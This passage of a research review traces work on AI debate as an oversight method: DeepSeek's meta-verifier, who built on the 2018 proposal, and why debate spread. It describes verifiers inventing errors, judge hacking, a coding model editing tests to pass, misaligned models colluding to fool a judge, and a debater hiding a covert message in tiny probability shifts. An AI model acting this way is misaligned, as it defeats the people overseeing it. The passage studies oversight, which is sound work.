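A verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score but justifying it with errors that did not exist. Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the problems in the verifier's report were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained just as accurate.

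The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the reasons in the self-assessment hold up, the rewards are:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Says it is correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Says it is fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Admits the flaw | 0.24 |
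| Fatally flawed | Says it is correct | 0 |

A model that cannot solve a problem therefore does better to admit it than to bluff.

As the proofs became harder to check, the researchers replaced human scores with repeated checks by the models. Several verifiers examined each proof, and meta-verifiers voted on whether the reported errors were real. The last two rounds of training used no new human scores. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

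The meta-verifier addresses the fault that Google DeepMind and Wells and colleagues found in their critics. Bob is rewarded when Alice loses, so an invented error earns him as much as a real one if the judge believes it. DeepSeek's verifier gains nothing from making the proof writer fail, and loses reward for inventing errors. The method depends on experts who can reliably score proofs and critiques at the start, which may not be possible for the questions that debate is meant to address. It also has no contest between equals and no fixed, weaker judge, so it is not debate in the sense of the 2018 proposal.

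Li and colleagues nevertheless call it "debate-like". Shao and colleagues do not mention debate, and none of the works they cite is about it. They base their approach on the observation that people can find errors in a proof without seeing a correct one, and on signs that Google's models could already check and improve their own proofs. They may have known of the debate proposal, but nothing in their paper suggests they drew on it.

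## How much of the work is independent of the originators

DeepSeek's training method resembles debate but doesn't seem to come from it. For research that does build on the 2018 proposal, author lists, employers and acknowledgements show how close each group was to the originators, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

### A test with three grades

Each piece of work in the table below gets one of three grades:

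1. *Direct*: an originator is an author.
2. *Linked*: at least one author was an originator's colleague during the research or shortly before, had already written with him about AI oversight, or had a grant from Irving's programme at AISI.
3. *None found*: no such link appears.

| Work | Connection to an originator | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trials with people, 2019–2020 | Irving and Christiano are authors | Direct |
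| Three protocols with proofs, 2023, 2025 and February 2026 | Irving is an author | Direct |
| AISI's safety case sketch, 2025 | Irving is an author | Direct |
| Anthropic's experiment with Claude 2, 2023 | Amodei heads the company | Linked |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Some authors worked at Anthropic | Linked |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Some authors worked at Anthropic | Linked |
| Google DeepMind's nine-task study, 2024 | Irving had just left; Jonah Brown-Cohen had written with him | Linked |
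| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Brown-Cohen is an author | Linked |
| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Jacob Pfau, Irving's colleague, is an author | Linked |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Pfau is an author | Linked |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | All four authors had written with Irving | Linked |
| *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, 2026 | Konstantinos Voudouris had written with Irving | Linked |
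| Parrish and colleagues, two papers, 2022 | New York University (NYU) and Stony Brook | None found |
| Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024 | NYU | None found |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Julian Michael is an author | None found |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Palaestra Research | None found |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly Argentine universities | None found |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Brown University | None found |
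| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly University of Chicago | None found |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Harvard | None found |
| Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026 | MIT | None found |
| *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026 | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | None found |

Of the 25 works in the table, five are direct, nine are linked, and eleven have no visible link. These numbers depend on how strictly a link is defined. Three of the linked works count only because some of their authors worked at Amodei's company, though he did not co-write any of them. If only links to Irving counted, six works would be linked and fourteen would have no visible link.

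Finding no tie to the originators also doesn't establish that a team is independent. A university team could have received funding from AISI's Alignment Project without the author list showing it.

For its first seven years, debate research came almost entirely from people connected to the originators or to NYU. Only four of the eleven unlinked works appeared before 2026, and all four had an author who had worked on debate or its test questions at NYU. The other seven appeared in 2026 and came from seven different groups.

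### Theory and experiments

The evidence that work on debate depends on its originators is strongest for the theoretical research. Irving co-wrote three of the four protocols with proofs published between 2023 and 2026. Li and colleagues, who wrote the fourth, had joined him in correcting an earlier protocol. Three of these four people were outsiders who became involved by finding the error in the 2025 proof, so they were not simply Irving's recruits. But they worked on a problem that he and Brown-Cohen had defined. AISI, where Irving was chief scientist, also ran a fund for work on theoretical guarantees about AI.

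Chen, Kalai and Xi at MIT and the three CSIRO researchers have published theory and have no apparent link to Irving. Both groups started from his work, but neither set out to promote it. The MIT group wanted to remove the second debater, and the CSIRO group looked for a weakness in a protocol that Irving had co-written.

However, no originator is an author of any experiment in the table after OpenAI's own trials. Google DeepMind is the best example of a group that continued without an originator. Irving led a team there until he left for AISI in 2024, and the company published its most important debate experiment more than two years later. At OpenAI, by contrast, the people who had run the human trials had moved on by 2021.

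#### Different reasons for studying debate

Several groups also wanted to use debate for a different purpose. The 2018 proposal was a way for people to supervise AI. In their summary of the 2026 experiment, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, because an AI agent's attempt at one task can run to millions of tokens, more than any person could read quickly enough. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol.

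The team's main reason for wanting accurate rewards is also more specific. A coding model might learn that it can pass a test by editing the test. If training rewards enough tricks like this, the model may start to act as though the ends justify the means in other areas too. The team hopes debate will catch such tricks before training reinforces them, and sees this as the main benefit, rather than training on special datasets about honesty or deception.

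The newer groups brought questions from their own fields. Liu and colleagues modelled their debates on American school competitions and took their rhetorical tricks from research on bias in people, language models and algorithms. Carro and colleagues tested juries because they came to debate from research on the wisdom of crowds. The CSIRO researchers treated a debate as a communication channel and measured how much information it could leak, in bits.

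Even groups that choose a different question can be influenced by the originators. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Carro and colleagues cite Irving and AISI's research agenda for the suggestion that several judges might help, and they present their jury experiments as a test of it. They had no visible employment or funding ties to AISI, yet its list of open problems helped shape their work.

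#### Are critical results a sign of independence?

Eight of the eleven unlinked works reported a null or largely critical result, or proposed an alternative to debate. NYU's two experiments in 2022 found no benefit. Guan and Hou could not get models to learn prover-estimator debate, and Carro and colleagues found that debate did little for most model judges. Liu and colleagues criticized debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The Chicago group removed the contest, the MIT group removed the opponent, and the CSIRO group showed that an honest verdict is not enough.

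These groups' criticism of debate is poor evidence of their independence, because the originators' circle has been just as critical. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, still the most serious problem for debate, while working on the proposal at OpenAI. Irving said in 2026 that he had no good solution to that problem. Google DeepMind researchers, including one of Irving's regular co-authors, wrote that judge hacking was probably the default result of debate training.

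The critical results also suggest that people close to the proposal have not hidden its failures, so a result's link to Irving is not a good reason to discount it.

### Bowman, Brown-Cohen and other champions

Sixteen of the 25 works have at least one of five people as an author: Irving, Samuel Bowman, Julian Michael, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Jacob Pfau. Eight of the other nine date from 2026.

Bowman connects NYU with Anthropic. He helped write the QuALITY questions, the papers on both null results of 2022 and the 2023 trial with student debaters, and the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. In his December 2023 talk, Bowman called the NYU and Anthropic agenda a "fork" of the older ideas, a programmers' term for a copy of a project that then develops separately. He credited Tamera Lanham, a collaborator at Anthropic, with helping turn the agenda into a coherent plan.

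Bowman had his own aim for the fork, which was to get reliable answers to factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. An unreliable answer would be useless, so he was willing to leave many debates undecided. When an audience member suggested copying peer review, where authors defend what they believe, Bowman replied that nobody should assume a model believes what it argues. He thought a criminal trial was a better comparison, because everyone's motives there are suspect.

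Michael led the 2023 trial, co-wrote two later studies and advised Elasky and colleagues, who thank him in their June update. He has also rejected one of the larger hopes for debate, held by some researchers, that a truthful AI would solve alignment because people could ask it what it ought to do. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he objected that a judge can check whether an AI followed an instruction without knowing what the person who gave it really wanted. What people want can also differ from what they would want after more thought, and no judge has access to that. He proposed experiments in which an AI first helps people work out and state their wishes, and called for safeguards against manipulation.

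Brown-Cohen is the main link between theory and practice. He co-wrote the papers on all four protocols and both Google DeepMind experiments. Pfau co-wrote AISI's safety case and two of the 2026 studies of how debate training might work, then helped found Resolution with Irving. Rohin Shah has followed debate longer than any of these four. He described the proposal in his newsletter in 2018, challenged Demski's version of it in 2020, and co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2026 paper.

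Michael et al. and Khan et al. both found that people judged about 10 percentage points more accurately with debate than with consultancy. The two studies shared an author, a set of questions and a comparison that NYU had introduced, so the second was only a partly independent check on the first. Google DeepMind's 2024 study is a better check because it had a different team and covered nine tasks. It also found that debate had an advantage over consultancy, but all of its judges were models.

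Some of the work also shares a funder. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2023 trial and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, supported Elasky and colleagues. Christiano was one of the foundation's technical advisers when Filan interviewed him in December 2021. That role could have given him influence, but there is no evidence that he had any part in these grants.

### What Christiano, Amodei and Barnes did next

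Only Irving consistently kept promoting debate, which makes it easier to tell how much of its spread was due to the originators than if all of them had.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and running tests of advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. By November 2026 he had also joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI.

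None of these jobs was about debate. Christiano commented on NYU's null result in 2022, but he is not an author of any debate study in the table after OpenAI's trials. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his current view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Debate is one way to build a better grader, so on this view it is useful but only temporarily.

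Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company became one of the main places for debate research in 2023 and 2024. From the known history, Bowman seems more likely than Amodei to have brought the idea there, because he arrived with a debate project already under way at NYU. Amodei's support may still have made the work there easier.

Beth Barnes did more than anyone except Irving to develop the proposal at OpenAI, though she was not one of its three originators. By her 2021 interview with Filan, she no longer worked on debate or amplification, but she was still explaining how they relate. She later founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Her 2025 exchange with Irving's colleagues about obfuscated arguments shows that she still followed debate, as a critic.

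### Why debate spread when it did

Several features of debate made it easy for others to take up. Each should have had its effect at a particular time, so the dates help show which ones mattered.

#### A precise game

Irving and colleagues described debate as a game with players, moves and a winner, and other researchers could change one part of it at a time. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, Carro and colleagues replaced the judge with a jury, and Google DeepMind kept only the first answer once training had finished.

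Exact rules also let outsiders look for loopholes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines the 2023 protocol for questions on which people disagree. In that protocol, the judge accepts any probability from Alice that is close enough to people's real answers, which in the simplest case means within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

Alice can use that margin to send a message. She might put every figure 0.1 points too high to hint at one thing and 0.1 points too low to hint at another. Each figure passes the check and reveals almost nothing, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The judge reaches the right verdict but also receives information about a question nobody asked. The CSIRO researchers suggest that Bob should look for errors in the same direction over many steps, though this requires more checking by the judge.

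Nobody could have found this loophole in a vague proposal, so the later work depended on the game being precise. Precision didn't cause that work, though, since the game was already precise in 2018 and few outsiders ran experiments with it for the next three years.

#### A ready set of questions

QuALITY fits the dates much better. NYU published it in 2021, and every debate experiment in the table from 2022 to 2024 used it.

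However, the NYU group that ran the first experiments with QuALITY also created it, so it spread NYU's version of debate more than the original proposal. It also cannot explain the growth in 2026, because most groups that year used mathematics, programs, detective stories or factual claims instead. Of the experiments after 2024 in the table, only Guan and Hou's used QuALITY.

#### Capable and cheap models

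Experiments with AI debaters began when they did because models had become able to argue. Bowman said in December 2023 that models could barely handle QuALITY debates nine months earlier. Quanta Magazine dated the first evidence that debates between two language models help a judge to 2024, six years after the proposal. The magazine credited the first of the two studies to Anthropic, although its authors came from six organisations.

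Lower costs then allowed small groups to enter the field. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. A prize from Zurich AI Safety gave them free use of Anthropic's models. The company Thinking Machines gave Elasky and colleagues free use of its own service, and neither team had to train a model.

Training models through debate is still harder to spread. Michael predicted in 2024 that it would suit organisations with many people and a lot of computing power, and the largest experiment came from Google DeepMind. Smaller teams have trained open models, with less encouraging results.

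#### Public code

Carro and colleagues published their data and code, and Liu and colleagues released their 68 debates. These releases should help others check and extend the work, but both came in 2026, too late to explain how the idea reached these groups. Google DeepMind's experiment used a private set of problems and a private training algorithm, so outsiders cannot repeat it exactly.

#### Problems that theorists recognised

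Complexity theorists had studied similar games long before 2018. According to Li and colleagues, the idea of all-powerful players persuading a limited judge goes back to work from 1981, and the idea of players competing to convince a judge goes back to papers from 1997 and 2013.

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave theorists a further reason to care, by connecting debate to one of their oldest problems: proving that some task needs a large circuit. They had shown that if a circuit of *m* gates can solve a problem, a judge can settle a debate about it by reading at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. Suppose somebody proves that for a question of *n* bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* + 6. Then

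log₂ *m* + 3 ≥ log₂ *n* + 6, so *m* ≥ 8*n*.

Any circuit for the problem would need at least eight gates per bit of the question. The best lower bound that they knew of for an explicit problem in NP was about five gates per bit. Proving even a modest-looking fact about debate would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

The link may attract more theorists, but it came too late to explain the work of 2023 and 2025. Theorists outside Irving's circle could have recognised the older similarities in 2018, but they published no protocol with a proof until much later, so those similarities don't explain the timing of the theory either. Irving's own persistence explains it better.

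#### A problem that companies already had

The growth of AI feedback was probably the main reason debate entered training experiments in 2026. Once companies use models to grade other models, they need a way to stop the model in training from fooling its grader. Google DeepMind's researchers present debate as a remedy for this problem, which they would face even if no one had proposed debate in 2018. They had also tried simpler remedies, but showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than ordinary training, and making the model write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

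### Other research called "debate"

A search for papers about AI debate would greatly overstate the proposal's influence, because a separate body of research uses the same word. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they settle on a common answer, often by majority vote. Kenton and colleagues list its uses as text assessment, translation, mathematical reasoning and factual accuracy.

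The purpose is to get a better answer from the models when somebody uses them. This doesn't require a judge weaker than the debaters, and no debater gains from another's mistake. The benefit may come mostly from asking several times, so if three models each write three answers, the fair comparison is a vote among nine separate answers. Kenton and colleagues cite Huang and others (2024), who found that debate was no better at reasoning than a majority vote with the same number of answers.

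In debate in the 2018 sense, unlike in this research, the debaters compete and a judge who knows less or can do less decides between them. Some recent work has only one of these features. Jiang and colleagues kept the weak judge but told the models to resolve their disagreement. DeepSeek trained critics of critics but did not have equals compete. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li used debates between strong models to train the weak supervisor, whereas Google DeepMind left its judge unchanged.

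The two bodies of research have also started to mix. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (2025) combines terms from both in its title. Carro and colleagues had two debaters compete, as in the 2018 proposal, then let the judges discuss the case in a way that closely resembles multi-agent debate.

### Do companies use debate to train their released models?

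There is no public evidence that any company uses debate outside research. The clearest statement comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers call their 2026 experiment an early step and plan to continue it as research. They want to try debate on "fuzzy" tasks, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research, which can't be checked automatically. They suggest measuring progress on these tasks with a stronger model that takes no part in the training. They also want to stop critics from hacking the judge without limiting what critics can write.

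The paper gives practical reasons why a company might hesitate to use debate. Debate needed more training steps than ordinary RLAIF to reach its best accuracy. One model played both roles, so learning one may have interfered with learning the other, but using two separate models would double the memory required. Debate also makes the training software more complicated.

The team thinks developers could also use debate after training, by occasionally running a full debate on the model's work to look for bad behaviour. They would have to train the model by debate first, because two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

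Anthropic's published work on debate, from 2023 and 2024, consists of experiments. The company still studies the wider problem of scalable oversight. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can do research on that problem, but this does not show whether debate has a place in Anthropic's plans. OpenAI helps to fund the Alignment Project and gave NYU free use of GPT-4 for the 2023 trial, but this support does not show that OpenAI uses the results.

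Companies keep many details of their training secret, so one could be using debate without having announced it. The closest confirmed case is DeepSeek's mathematical model, but its method lacks the contest that defines debate.
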